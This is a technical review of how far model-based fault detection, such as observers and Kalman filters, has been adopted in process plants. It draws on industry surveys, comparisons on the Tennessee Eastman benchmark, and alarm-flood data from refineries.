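
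### A forecast nobody seems to have checked

The members expected fault detection to become far more important. Its share of high ratings rises by 30 points to 78 per cent, level with PID control and behind only model-predictive control. Only "intelligent control" gains more (35 points). Part of the rise reflects general optimism, since 14 of the 16 items go up, by an average of 19 points.

IFAC describes the forecast as covering five years. Samad and colleagues give five years in their table heading, but the question they quote is about the next ten. The forecast period therefore ended in March 2023 or will end in March 2028.

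An earlier poll is of little use for finding a trend. IFAC's *Survey-Apr2015* (2015) went to members of a pilot version of the committee. Samad published the results in a 2017 magazine article, which Thapliyal (2019) summarises in *The Industry-Academia split in Control Systems*. More than half of the 23 respondents gave high ratings to each of five technologies: PID control, model-predictive control, system identification, process data analytics and soft sensing (estimating a quantity that no instrument measures on line). Fault detection is not among the five, so if it was on the list, it scored 50 per cent or less, much as it did in 2018. With so few respondents, one person changing their mind moves a rating by more than four points, and the committee had grown and changed before the second poll.

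The impact survey does not seem to have been repeated since. Samad (2019), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, the chair's report on the committee's work, mentions a different survey of 78 respondents from industry and government, which asked, among other things, what non-technical requirements future products would have to meet. Samad and Brooks (2023), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, list selected accomplishments of the committee up to July 2023 and do not include a repeat of the impact survey.

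There is some reason to doubt the forecast even without checking it. In the early 2000s Venkatasubramanian wrote that people in the process industries saw automating the response to abnormal events, which starts with fault detection, as the next major challenge in control. He cited an estimate that handling these events poorly cost the American petrochemical industry about $20 billion a year. So plants had a motive and experts expected progress more than 15 years before the committee again said that most of the gain was still to come.

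### What Japanese companies used in 2009

Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* reports the results of a questionnaire that comes closer to measuring adoption, because it asked engineers about their own companies. The companies belonged to a process systems engineering committee that the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science runs with universities and industry. In 2009 they graded their use of each method from A to D, with 19 or 20 companies answering for each method.

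| Method | A: standard, always applied if necessary | B: applied, but not standard | C: applied sometimes | D: not applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward control | 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Linear model-predictive control | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Soft sensors | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Statistical process control | 0 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| State feedback control | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Neural-network-based control | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 |

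The published table has no row for fault detection, so it offers only indirect evidence about observers. The closest technique it lists is state feedback, which acts on all the state variables of a process and usually needs an observer to estimate the ones the plant doesn't measure. Of 19 companies, 15 did not use state feedback and the other four used it only sometimes. Companies with so little experience of observers in control are unlikely to have run many of them as fault detectors, though the survey doesn't rule it out.

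Fifteen of the 19 companies did not use statistical process control either, which fits poorly with the usual account that plants chose statistics over observers. The term could cover simple single-variable control charts as well as principal component analysis, and some engineers may have taken it to mean a way of controlling a process, since it appeared in a list of control methods. Even so, the answers give no sign that statistical monitoring was common in Japanese chemical plants in 2009. If these companies are typical, plants mainly relied on alarm limits and operators instead of observers.

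The companies did use dynamic models for other purposes. They reported 305 applications of model-predictive control, up from 197 in 1995, each of which needs a model of how the process responds over time. So, at least in the units that had model-predictive control, the lack of observers can't be explained simply by an inability to obtain dynamic models. The spread of model-predictive control had more to do with the money it earned.

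Soft sensors were more numerous, with 439 in use, but only 25 of them used physical models, while 386 used one of two kinds of linear regression on plant data. A company could therefore run hundreds of estimation algorithms without using any observers of the kind in Beard's thesis.

### What the Japanese engineers found hard

The same questionnaire provides some of the evidence from plants that the algebraic analysis of model error lacked. When respondents were asked about general problems with model-predictive control, 26 per cent of the answers were low robustness against model error and 23 per cent were difficulty in tuning. On a separate question about maintenance, 44 per cent were the transfer of engineering knowledge between people and 33 per cent were the response to deteriorating performance. For soft sensors, the most common complaint was that accuracy declined as the process changed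 (29 per cent), followed by the time and cost of acquiring data (22 per cent). Kano and Ogawa mention loss of catalyst activity and build-up of scale as typical causes of change.

These answers confirm that models of real plants go out of date and that keeping them current requires staff who are in short supply. The answers concern controllers and estimators, but the same drift is likely to affect a detector more. A predictive controller with a slightly wrong model can still be useful because it corrects its plan with each new measurement, but in a detector the model error can look like a fault.

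Kano and Ogawa also give reasons why companies avoided most of the theoretically advanced control methods. Nobody sold them as practical, easy-to-use tools, and developing them in-house was troublesome. The success of model-predictive control had also left engineers with little motivation to try anything more theoretical. These reasons are Kano and Ogawa's interpretation, but they were well placed to offer one, since Kano worked at Kyoto University and Ogawa had spent many years at Mitsubishi Chemical. Their point about tools is consistent with the survey, in which 94 per cent of the model-predictive controllers came from vendors.

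Companies may have had software for finding faults even though the table has no row for it. Sumitomo Chemical, for example, developed LoopDiag, which assesses how well PID loops perform and looks for sticking valves, the fault in the heated-tank example. It diagnosed 12 valve failures in 118 loops, but only four of those valves had developed trouble, so two-thirds of the diagnoses were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable to an engineer who can check a dozen valves, but an operator would find it hard to tolerate in an alarm.

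Later in the paper, Kano and Ogawa write that process engineers "have a dream" of a plant simulator built on rigorous physical models, which would one day detect and diagnose abnormal situations, among other uses. This suggests that large Japanese chemical companies were not routinely using such models for detection in 2009, since Ogawa would almost certainly have known if they were.

The low figures are unlikely to understate use in Japanese chemical plants as a whole, because companies that join a committee with university researchers are probably more open to new methods than most. But the result may not carry over to other industries or countries. Kano and Ogawa note that the Japanese steel industry had many applications of modern control theory, including a robust method that none of the 19 respondents used, so a single adoption figure can't describe all process plants.

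Another part of the same paper shows what a better survey would look like. Kano and Ogawa count 5,006 PID loops in 24 production units at Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant, more than 500 applications of older advanced methods such as feedforward control, and 54 linear and two nonlinear model-predictive controllers. A similar inventory of fault detectors, from even a few dozen plants, would be more useful than further opinion polls.

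### From a published application to a working system

The book chapter *Industrial Applications of Model-Based Approaches to Fault Diagnosis* examined how many model-based systems had reached the workplace, starting from the hypothesis that few if any were finding practical use. It found that developers had applied most of the systems to real rather than hypothetical devices, but that only one, MIDAS, was in use in the workplace. The chapter also discusses why MIDAS succeeded where others had not.

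This is the most direct evidence for limited adoption, but it has two serious weaknesses. The abstract doesn't give the number of systems the investigators examined or the period they covered, so we can't calculate a success rate from the single success.

The second weakness is that "model-based" is ambiguous. Artificial-intelligence researchers also use the term for programs that reason about causes without numerical equations, and Venkatasubramanian's review has a branch for such "qualitative" models. An online catalogue lists the chapter under both AI-based problem solving and fault detection. If the investigators looked mainly at qualitative systems, their result provides little evidence about observers and parity equations. MIDAS itself may not compute residuals.

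The chapter's distinction between a real device and a workplace still applies to the rest of the literature. Isermann and Ballé's 1997 review of trends counted published applications of model-based methods. Such a count can show which methods researchers preferred and which machines they tried them on, but not how many detectors stayed in service after the project ended.

A more recent study, *Finding Faults* (2020), has the same limitation. It aims to give a snapshot of fault diagnosis as people practise it, but its evidence is what people publish about it in aerospace, cars and industrial control. It concludes that the techniques in the most mature papers have moved beyond the laboratory and are proving valuable in real environments. This conclusion and the book chapter's apparently opposite finding can both be true, because the most mature papers are a selection of successes and two of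 the three sectors are not process plants. Like the more pessimistic sources, *Finding Faults* reports that building sufficiently complete models takes a lot of labour.

Publications could also understate adoption. Samad and colleagues report that several committee members knew of successful products that used control technology the companies had never publicised. Companies may want to keep this confidential, or may gain nothing from writing about it. Industry's share of attendance at IFAC events fell from 19 per cent in 2000–2002 to 14 per cent in 2012–2014, so people who know what industry uses became a smaller part of the audience and probably of the authorship.

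Secrecy could easily hide a detector inside an aircraft computer or a car's engine controller, but it is a less convincing explanation for the few reports from refineries. Plants buy much of their advanced software from vendors, who have good reason to advertise their sales. The spread of model-predictive control is easy to document largely because vendors published their figures. If a vendor had sold thousands of observers to refineries, reviewers would probably have heard about it.

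### Reviewers' verdicts

Much of the case for limited adoption rests on experts' impressions of the field. Venkatasubramanian writes that most work on model-based diagnosis was in the aerospace, mechanical and electrical literature, and that there had been little work on applying observers to fault diagnosis in chemical processes, but he gives no count. He cites a parity-equation design illustrated on a distillation column, a Kalman-filter case study of a catalytic cracking unit, and observers for a stirred-tank reactor that his own group evaluated in simulation. None of these examples describes routine use. His remark is about research, though, and it raises the possibility that plants had few observers because few chemical engineers had tried to design any.

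Venkatasubramanian's comparison of the methods is more systematic. He and his colleagues judge each family against ten features that a diagnostic system should have. The table below lists each feature with what he writes about it, either for model-based methods or for diagnosis in general.

| Desirable feature | Venkatasubramanian's comment |
|---|---|
| Quick detection | Conflicts with tolerable performance in normal operation, for any method |
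| Ability to tell faults apart | Conflicts with rejecting model errors |
| Robustness to noise and uncertainty | Most model-based designs allow only for additive errors |
| Recognition of new kinds of fault | No guarantee that residuals respond to a fault nobody modelled |
| Advance estimate of classification errors | Model-based methods can't provide it |
| Adaptability to changes in the plant | Designers of model-based methods had not considered it |
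| Explanation of how a fault arose and spread | Model-based methods don't support it |
| Low modelling effort | Accurate models of chemical processes are complex or unavailable |
| Modest storage and computing | Large plants need many filters, but this may no longer be a serious obstacle |
| Identification of several faults at once | Difficult in general, because faults interact |

Venkatasubramanian concludes that no single method, model-based or otherwise, meets all ten requirements. He finds that model-based methods lack several features that matter to operators. An operator who gets an alarm wants to know where the trouble started, and he considers such explanations very important for a system's credibility. An observer shows only that a number has exceeded a threshold. Beard's directional residuals could identify the failed actuator, but they do not trace how the failure spread through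 the plant.

Some of the criticisms also apply to competing methods. A principal component model needs refitting too when the plant changes, and its squared prediction error is no more useful for explaining a fault's history. The criticism about new faults is slightly overstated, because an observer's residual will often respond to a fault that nobody modelled. However, designs that decouple disturbances can miss such a fault, as with the blown fuse in the three-zone oven.

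Venkatasubramanian used the literature to judge the methods on the ten features, and didn't survey plants that had tried the methods and given them up. His comparison can suggest why plants might avoid observers, but it can't show that they did, or that the lack of an explanation facility mattered more to them than the cost of a model. He also had an interest in the outcome. He favours hybrids that combine several methods, and his group had developed one that a Honeywell consortium adopted as the basis for a commercial system.

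Another expert source appears to contradict him. A 2019 report on the process industries from the IEEE Control Systems Society lists automatic fault detection and diagnosis among the high-impact successes of process control. The same passage cites a vendor with more than 1,000 implementations of model-predictive control, but it gives no such figure for fault detection. "Fault detection and diagnosis" could also refer to statistical or rule-based systems as well as observers. Both sources could be right if the successes did not use model-based methods.

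*Fault diagnosis methods and their applications in the process industry* recommends that developers first find out which faults cause the main production losses, then choose a method based on the most common faults and their characteristics. Following that advice, developers would use an observer only for the faults it suits. The review also notes that model-based methods have traditionally been the most actively studied detection methods in fault-tolerant control systems. In aerospace, a workshop report listed on IFAC's site as *Industrial and Academic Experience in Aerospace Fault Detection and Diagnosis* has a section contrasting the views of industry and academia.

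Recent reviews for the process industries have largely moved on to machine learning. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) offers a survey with a "practical perspective", and all ten authors give university addresses. *Advancing chemical manufacturing processes through data-driven approaches* (Kottavalasa and Snidaro, 2025) covers fault detection and concentrates on models learned from data. Work on observers continues, as the 2026 survey by Sheikhi and colleagues shows.

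The shift in research topics is weak evidence of what plants use. Researchers may have moved away from observers because industry had no use for them, but they may equally have followed the general enthusiasm for neural networks, which Japanese chemical companies were barely using for control in 2009. When university authors review mostly university papers, the literature can change direction completely without any change to the alarms in a refinery's control room.

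## What benchmark experiments found when the methods were compared

On the field's standard test plant, the best detectors with an explicit dynamic model did at least as well as the statistical ones. So the benchmark experiments don't show that observers detected fewer faults than cheaper methods, which would have given plants a good reason to avoid them. But few researchers have compared the two kinds directly. The developers of the winning detectors ran the two most useful experiments themselves, and didn't count the work of building the model in either.

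### The Tennessee Eastman plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and modelled on a real one. It turns four reactants into two products in a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) lists 52 recorded variables. Of these, 22 are frequent measurements of pressure, temperature, level and flow, 19 are compositions that analysers report only every 6 or 15 minutes, and 11 are the valve positions and flow settings that the controllers adjust.

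The usual set has 20 faults:

| Faults | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | A sudden step in the composition, temperature or supply of a feed, or in the temperature of cooling water |
| 8–12 | Random variation in a feed or in cooling water |
| 13 | A slow drift in the reaction kinetics |
| 14–15 | A sticking cooling-water valve |
| 16–20 | Causes that the designers did not disclose |

Some versions add a 21st fault, another sticking valve. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a newer set of simulations with 28 faults and several operating modes.

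A standard test run lasts 48 hours, with a sample every three minutes. The fault begins after eight hours, so each run has 160 healthy samples followed by 800 faulty ones. The detection rate is the share of faulty samples that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy samples that do. The delay is the time from the fault's start to the first alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates, so *Industrial Process Monitoring in the Big Data/Industry 4.0 Era* (2017) says detection rates can be compared only if the methods have the same false-alarm rate.

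Many papers combine the two rates into one number, which can mislead because most of the samples are faulty. A detector that always signals a fault classifies 800 of the 960 samples correctly, an accuracy of 83 per cent. Its F1-score, which averages the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty samples detected, is 0.91. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports a best F1-score of 0.896 for a neural network on this plant. If that score comes from standard runs, it is lower than the score of the detector that always signals a fault. The network is surely more useful, since it also kept false alarms low, but only the separate rates can show this.

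### Limits, principal components and neural networks

Most plants use limit checking, but these comparisons rarely include it. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It sets limits at three standard deviations on every sensor and compares them with four methods that learn from fault-free data. The table gives the paper's accuracy scores, in per cent, for six of the 17 faults it lists. The regression ensemble predicts each variable from all the others by linear regression and adds up the errors. The LSTM is a neural network that processes the data as a sequence.

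| Fault | Simple limits | Principal components | Regression ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: loss of feed A | 87.1 | 85.6 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| 13: drift in kinetics | 82.5 | 79.1 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| 11: reactor cooling water, random | 72.3 | 48.1 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| 10: temperature of feed C, random | 49.3 | 19.1 | 66.1 | 20.7 |
| 5: condenser cooling water, step | 41.0 | 16.4 | 99.7 | 28.6 |
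| 19: undisclosed | 42.3 | 8.9 | 69.4 | 22.8 |

Simple limits beat principal component analysis on all 17 faults. This is surprising because the literature usually treats simple limits as the method to improve on, but the comparison does not include a false-alarm rate for each method. With 53 variables, each limited to three standard deviations, about 13 per cent of healthy samples, or some 64 a day, would have at least one reading outside its limits if the variables were independent. Part of the limits' advantage may therefore come from alarms that would also have sounded on a healthy plant.

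The scores are also hard to interpret. On a standard run, a detector that never raises an alarm is right about only the 160 healthy samples, which gives it an accuracy of 17 per cent. Principal component analysis scored lower than that on fault 19, at 8.9 per cent, so either the runs were timed differently or the figures are not accuracies in the ordinary sense. The scores are still a fair guide to which faults are hard, but small differences between methods mean little.

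The methods differ most on Fault 5, in which warmer cooling water reaches the condenser. This fault is probably hard to detect because the controllers compensate for it, as they did for the stuck valve in the heated tank. Linear regression among the variables detects almost all of it, while the more complex LSTM misses most of it.

The 17 faults exclude faults 3, 9 and 15. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of feed D, fault 9 is random variation in that temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water. Researchers widely regard these three as undetectable and usually leave them out. Ammar Khodja and colleagues acknowledge this in their graph-network study, but they included the three faults and measured how often a faulty stretch of data got a higher anomaly score than a healthy one. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and their network scored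 0.500 on fault 3, 0.537 on fault 9 and 0.519 on fault 15.

The network also scored only 0.515 on fault 4, a step in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, which the same group's regression ensemble had detected almost perfectly. This is possibly because the network subtracts the average of each stretch of data before it compares the sensors, which would remove much of a step that is already complete. One method can barely detect a fault that another detects easily, so whether a fault counts as "undetectable" depends on the method as much as on the fault.

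Detection rates also depend on fault size. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) simulated faults 3, 4 and 9 at much lower amplitudes than earlier work had used, and in only one of ten plants monitored together. Principal component analysis detected none of them, while methods that allow for curved relations among the variables detected some. Fault 4 is easy to detect at its usual size, so the benchmark's high scores are partly due to how large Downs and Vogel made their faults.

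Partial knowledge of the process can improve fault detection even without a full dynamic model. *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics* (2002) combined records of normal operation with a map of which variables influence which, drawn up with a plant engineer's knowledge. On the Tennessee Eastman data, this method detected and identified faults better than principal component analysis and other purely data-driven techniques. An engineer can supply such a map without estimating any coefficients, so it takes far less work to produce than an observer.

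### Kalman filters on the same plant

Zhou and Zhu (2023), in *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection*, ran actual observers on the Tennessee Eastman data. They built their dynamic models from the data by system identification, without using the plant's chemistry. The detectors had much the same information as principal component analysis, so better knowledge of the plant cannot explain any advantage they showed.

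Zhou and Zhu compared the Kalman filter's innovation (its prediction error) with the residual from running the model open loop, which amounts to an observer with a gain of zero. Many designers choose the Kalman filter for fault detection because it gives the best estimate of the state and because the known statistics of its innovations make it easy to compute a threshold.

That choice can work poorly for slow or steady faults. The filter removes the predictable part of the disturbance from its residual, and because a constant fault is even more predictable, the filter removes a larger share of it. Zhou and Zhu prove that when the fault and the disturbance both change slowly, and the fault changes more slowly, the open-loop residual has the higher fault-to-noise ratio. The sensor bias in the heated tank faded from the residual in the same way, though without noise.

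In 5,000 simulations of a small system with a perfect model and a sudden, lasting fault, all the detectors had a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent. A Kalman filter that summed its last 11 squared innovations raised an alarm on 2 per cent of the faulty samples, while the open-loop residual did so on 80 per cent. Smoothing the open-loop residual with a low-pass filter raised this to 92 per cent but increased the average delay from 13 samples to 159. For a fault that oscillated, the best detector was a Kalman filter with a window of 2,001 samples, and the unsmoothed open-loop residual was useless. The right residual therefore depends on the fault, which the designer may not know in advance.

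On the Tennessee Eastman plant they gave detection rates for the three faults that others leave out. All the detectors in this table use models fitted to the data:

| Detector | Fault 3 | Fault 9 | Fault 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse canonical variate analysis | 16.3% | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| Subspace-aided residuals | 6.4% | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| Open-loop model | 18.6% | 8.4% | 21.1% |
| Kalman filter, latest sample only | 26.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
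| Kalman filter, last 21 samples | 91.1% | 74.6% | 86.9% |
| Open-loop model with a selected filter | 93.9% | 84.4% | 91.5% |

The last detector applies a bank of filters to the open-loop residual and selects the best one, without needing fault records. On fault 9 it detected 84.4 per cent of the faulty samples, while another detector with a fitted dynamic model detected 0.9 per cent. The choice of filter and window mattered far more than whether the detector had a dynamic model. A plant that tried one observer and got a poor result could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about observers in general.

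These results are the best evidence that observers need not perform worse than other methods, but they don't prove that faults 3, 9 and 15 are easy to detect after all. Zhou and Zhu averaged the false-alarm rates over all 21 faults and didn't report them separately for these three. The average rose as the Kalman filter's window grew, and where the Kalman filter matched the selected-filter method on detection, it had more false alarms. The Kalman filter's average delay was also very poor at every window length. The selected-filter method is Zhou and Zhu's own, from an earlier paper, and the table doesn't include principal component analysis.

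### A model built from material balances

A detector derived from physics needs a model of the plant's physical behaviour. In *Model-based fault detection and diagnosis of complex chemical processes*, Tidriri, Chatti and colleagues (2018) built one for the Tennessee Eastman plant using a bond graph, a diagram of how a system stores and exchanges energy or material, from which the system's equations can be derived systematically. They say only a few earlier papers had tried to cover the dynamics of the whole plant, because its physical behaviour is so hard to model.

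The model yields 18 residuals, most easily understood as balances. One of them follows reactant A through the zone where the feeds mix:

r = (A entering in three streams) − (A building up in the zone) − (A leaving for the reactor)

On a healthy plant, the terms of the balance cancel. If the supply of A fails or a flow meter gives a false reading, they leave a residual, which also indicates where in the plant to look. These balances use compositions as well as flows, so slow analysers limit how quickly some of them can respond.

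A year later, *Fault Training Matrix for Process Monitoring based on Structured Residuals*, by Tidriri, Chatti and colleagues, compared the bond-graph detector with published results for statistical methods on eight faults. The table's last column converts the reported false-alarm rates into falsely flagged samples per day, at one sample every three minutes. Dynamic principal component analysis adds time-lagged measurements, independent component analysis looks for sources of the readings that are independent and not just uncorrelated, and a Bayesian network links variables by conditional probabilities.

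| Method | Average detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components, first published result | 90.6% | 6.13% | 29 |
| Principal components, second published result | 90.9% | 1.56% | 7 |
| Dynamic principal components | 92.4% | 10.13% | 49 |
| Independent components | 99.0% | 2.75% | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 98.9% | 1.13% | 5 |
| Bond graph | 99.9% | 0.38% | 2 |

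The bond graph does better on both measures, so unequal false-alarm rates cannot explain its lead. But its margin over the best statistical methods is small. On a healthy run of 960 samples, the difference between false-alarm rates of 0.38 and 1.13 per cent is seven samples.

The eight faults also make the comparison easier than it looks. In the usual numbering they are 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12 and 13. On all of them except fault 5, simple limits came within five points of the best score in the experiment by Ammar Khodja and colleagues. A method that detects seven faults completely and the eighth a quarter of the time averages 90.6 per cent, which is the first figure for principal components, the oldest statistical method. Its gap to the bond graph may therefore be due to a single fault. The set excludes faults 3, 9 and 15. It also excludes 10, 16 and 19, which most methods had trouble with.

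Tidriri and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from published papers instead of rerunning the methods. *A comparison study of basic data-driven fault diagnosis and process monitoring methods* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2012) supplied several of them. Two published versions of principal component analysis have nearly the same detection rate, but one has four times as many false alarms. With that much variation within one method, a difference of a few points between methods could come from how each team set its thresholds.

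The detector also had the advantage of being designed with data from the same faults it was tested on. Tidriri and colleagues computed the residuals on data from each of the eight faults, noted which residuals crossed their thresholds, and kept five that together gave a different pattern of alarms for each fault. They argue that modern plants record plenty of data from both faulty and normal operation. *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* (2025), a review in the journal *Processes*, finds instead that faults are scarce in industrial records.

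The paper also claims that nobody had previously used a model to detect faults on this plant. Their 2018 paper mentions a few earlier attempts, and the subspace-aided method in Zhou and Zhu's comparison dates from 2009. The claim is too strong, but understandable, because the literature on this plant contains hundreds of statistical and neural detectors and only a handful of observers.

### Why so few observers entered

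Few benchmark studies used observers, for a reason that also applies to real plants. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note that engineers seldom used first-principles models for fault diagnosis because the models were complex and took too long to compute in real time. Most detectors used linear models fitted to data, which are accurate only near one operating point. The group thought faster computers were improving the situation by 2003, but the Tennessee Eastman papers of the next two decades mostly used statistical methods and then neural networks.

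Some researchers treat the absence of a model as part of the exercise. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) states that no prior information about the plant's mathematical model is available, so a monitor must use process data alone. But the plant is a computer simulation, so its equations do exist. Excluding them makes some sense, because an observer that copied them would have no model mismatch, which is impossible with a real plant. But it also means that most papers on this benchmark cannot show whether observers perform worse than data-driven methods.

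Observers are better suited to smaller systems. *Fault diagnosis methods and their applications in the process industry* concludes that existing methods are sufficient for single unit operations or small processes. Dash and other members of Venkatasubramanian's group tried observers on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, which is a single vessel. Success there would be weak evidence that observers would work on a plant with five connected units and a recycle stream, where an error in one unit's model spreads to the next.

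The DAMADICS benchmark is closer to real equipment. It is based on control valves at a sugar factory in Lublin, Poland, each with a pneumatic drive and positioner. It includes a simulated valve with 19 possible faults and recordings from the factory, some from days when staff deliberately introduced faults. A valve has few states, its physics is well known, and the controller constantly changes its input. According to the algebra of model error, these conditions favour a model-based detector. A good result for observers on DAMADICS would therefore support using them on actuators, but not on a distillation column.

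### The case against simulated benchmarks

*Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* argues that the field relies too heavily on simulations, especially Tennessee Eastman. Its analysis of a decade of papers found that a substantial portion still used simulated plants as their main test. According to the review, the Tennessee Eastman simulation runs at a steady state with fairly simple data, whereas real plants have worn equipment, changing feeds and people who intervene. Researchers build increasingly elaborate algorithms to gain a few points on the benchmark, and these gains shrink or disappear in a factory.

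This criticism is aimed at statistical methods and neural networks, not observers. If it is right, the scores of the best-scoring methods are inflated too, and a low benchmark score would be a weak reason to reject any method. The review says that no general framework for process monitoring has yet succeeded in industry. It reports successes for its authors' own methods, including savings of about 87 million yuan ($12.4 million) a year at one catalytic reforming unit, but it also says that no published industrial application has come with enough detail or data for others to check.

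Some of the review's complaints are out of date. The Tennessee Eastman data did once offer only hundreds of training samples, far too few for networks with thousands or millions of parameters. But the set that Ammar Khodja and colleagues used for their graph network has 500 fault-free training runs of 500 samples each, or 250,000 samples in all. Newer simulations with several operating modes also partly address the objection about steady conditions.

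The best argument for a shared simulation is that nothing else allows a fair comparison. Every method is tested on the same faults, and the start time of each fault is known, so researchers can measure detection delays and count false alarms. Companies rarely publish their data, and records from real plants often lack labels that separate faulty from normal operation, a difficulty Ammar Khodja and colleagues report for the pilot plants at their own institute. Nobody would let researchers repeatedly disable a working reactor's cooling to test an algorithm.

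This defence works only if researchers test on the simulation under the same rules. Many don't, so most published scores come from different tests. In their graph-network study, Ammar Khodja and colleagues list differences in how papers divide the data, which faults they leave out, whether they score single samples or longer stretches, and which measure they report. They conclude that these differences limit direct comparison of the scores.

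### What the scores leave out

Tables of detection rates don't show how many hours of work each method took. The bond-graph detector needed a model of the whole plant, while the regression ensemble that detected fault 5 needed only a file of normal data. In *Data-driven Residual Generation for Early Fault Detection with Limited Data*, Khorasgani, Farahat and Gupta (2021) say industry is interested in data-driven methods partly because they avoid the initial investment and expertise that an accurate model requires. They worked at Hitachi, and Khorasgani knew the alternative, having earlier published on robust model-based residuals. A plant manager could accept every number in the bond-graph table and still choose the Bayesian network, whose detection rate was one percentage point lower.

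The test runs also leave out maintenance. Each lasts two days, during which the simulated plant doesn't age and no pumps are replaced. The drift that the Japanese engineers complained of therefore never lowers a score, although *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* warns that it affects even hybrid models, which combine physics with learning. Deliberate moves to a new operating point also cause problems, as they did for the fixed threshold in the one-state plant. Observers may have an advantage here, since a model that includes the inputs can predict the effect of a deliberate change, but runs at a single operating point don't test this.

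The benchmark also covers only a fixed set of faults, while a real plant can fail in ways that nobody has listed. The benchmark's designers foresaw this problem and kept the causes of faults 16 to 20 secret. But researchers have had recordings of these faults for decades and can tune their methods on them without knowing the causes. A detector like Tidriri's, which selects its residuals by their response to eight recorded faults, might discard a residual that would have responded to a fault outside those eight.

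The experiments don't include operators, and the time operators need to find a fault's cause may matter more than anything the benchmark measures. *Industrial Process Monitoring in the Big Data/Industry 4.0 Era* estimates that the best detection method typically catches a fault only seconds, or minutes at most, before a good one does, while finding the cause can take hours or days. Most of the lost production comes from that search. Even if observers were clearly better at detection, they would then save a plant very little.

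Models could be more useful in that search. Statistical methods don't learn which variable drives the others, so they often flag every variable that a fault has affected, as with the valve and heater of the heated tank. Learning a graph of the plant did not solve this problem for Ammar Khodja and colleagues. None of the ten strongest links in their network matched any of 22 known physical connections, while ordinary correlation found four. A violated material balance at least points to a part of the plant. But when Tidriri and colleagues measured how often each method identified the right fault, the bond graph scored 88.7 per cent and the Bayesian network 95.8 per cent.

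## What process plants installed and kept running

Nearly every refinery and chemical plant relies on alarm limits, although the alarms have often worked poorly for operators. Some plants also run statistical monitors, and a few large companies run a simple detector on tens of thousands of control loops. There are few reports of model-based observers raising alarms in routine service. Yet many of the same plants paid for dynamic models to use in model-predictive control, so the cost of modelling can't fully explain this scarcity.

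### Alarm limits and alarm floods

Engineers set alarm limits in the distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the plant and feeds the operators' screens. Adding an alarm takes little more than typing in a number, so alarms accumulate. *The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium* (Downes, 2017), a presentation by a Honeywell safety adviser, describes a review of 4,000 tags at the Irving refinery in New Brunswick. A tag is a measuring or control point and can have several alarms. The refinery cut its configured alarms by 35 per cent.

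The main guidance on alarms is EEMUA 191, from an association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines their definitions. An alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes.

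EEMUA 191 recommends at most one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or 144 a day, according to Processing Magazine's *Emerson helps Rompetrol cut refinery alarms by more than 95%*. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* gives looser typical targets of fewer than 288 alarms a day per operator, with corrective action above 432.

Many sites have far exceeded these rates. The table shows alarms per day, converted from figures in Downes, Processing Magazine and HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing on human factors in the oil and gas industry.

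| Site | Alarms a day | After a clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shell's Shearwater platform, North Sea | 28,800 | 288 |
| Rompetrol refinery, Romania | about 66,000 | under 1,700 |
| Unnamed petrochemical plant | about 1,440 | not reported |
| Longford gas plant, Australia | 300–400 | not reported |

These totals cover whole sites, and the Rompetrol figures come from the vendor that did the work. But even if 20 operators had shared Rompetrol's alarms equally, each would have received more than 20 times the EEMUA rate.

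Many of these alarms were useless. At the petrochemical plant, nine alarms produced 85 per cent of the alarm activity, one of them sounded 921 times in a week, and 30 alarms were permanently on. Some of Rompetrol's alarms also stayed on during normal operation, according to Automation World's *Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%*.

In an alarm flood, the alarms may all be true, but one cause sets off so many that operators can't find the cause. Automation World's *Managing abnormal conditions pays process dividends* describes a European refinery where two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. More than 87 per cent were high priority, whereas Emerson's target is about 5 per cent. The details match the 1994 accident at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the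 British safety regulator HSE, lists the investigation of that accident as the key incident report on alarm handling.

At Longford, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms. One incident there had produced 8,500 alarms, at about 12 a minute. The plant's ordinary rate of 300 to 400 a day was below Emerson's action limit even if one operator received them all, so an acceptable average rate gives little protection against alarm floods. Honeywell's *Best Practices in Alarm Management* (2009) reports a similar result from a benchmark of member companies' sites. The sites could sustain acceptable average rates, but no operator console stayed within the flood target throughout data collection.

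Limit checking can also warn too late. The ExxonMobil patent *System and method for abnormal event detection* (Emigholz, Wang and colleagues, 2008) says that engineers often set the limits wide to avoid unimportant alarms, which can leave operators too little time to act.

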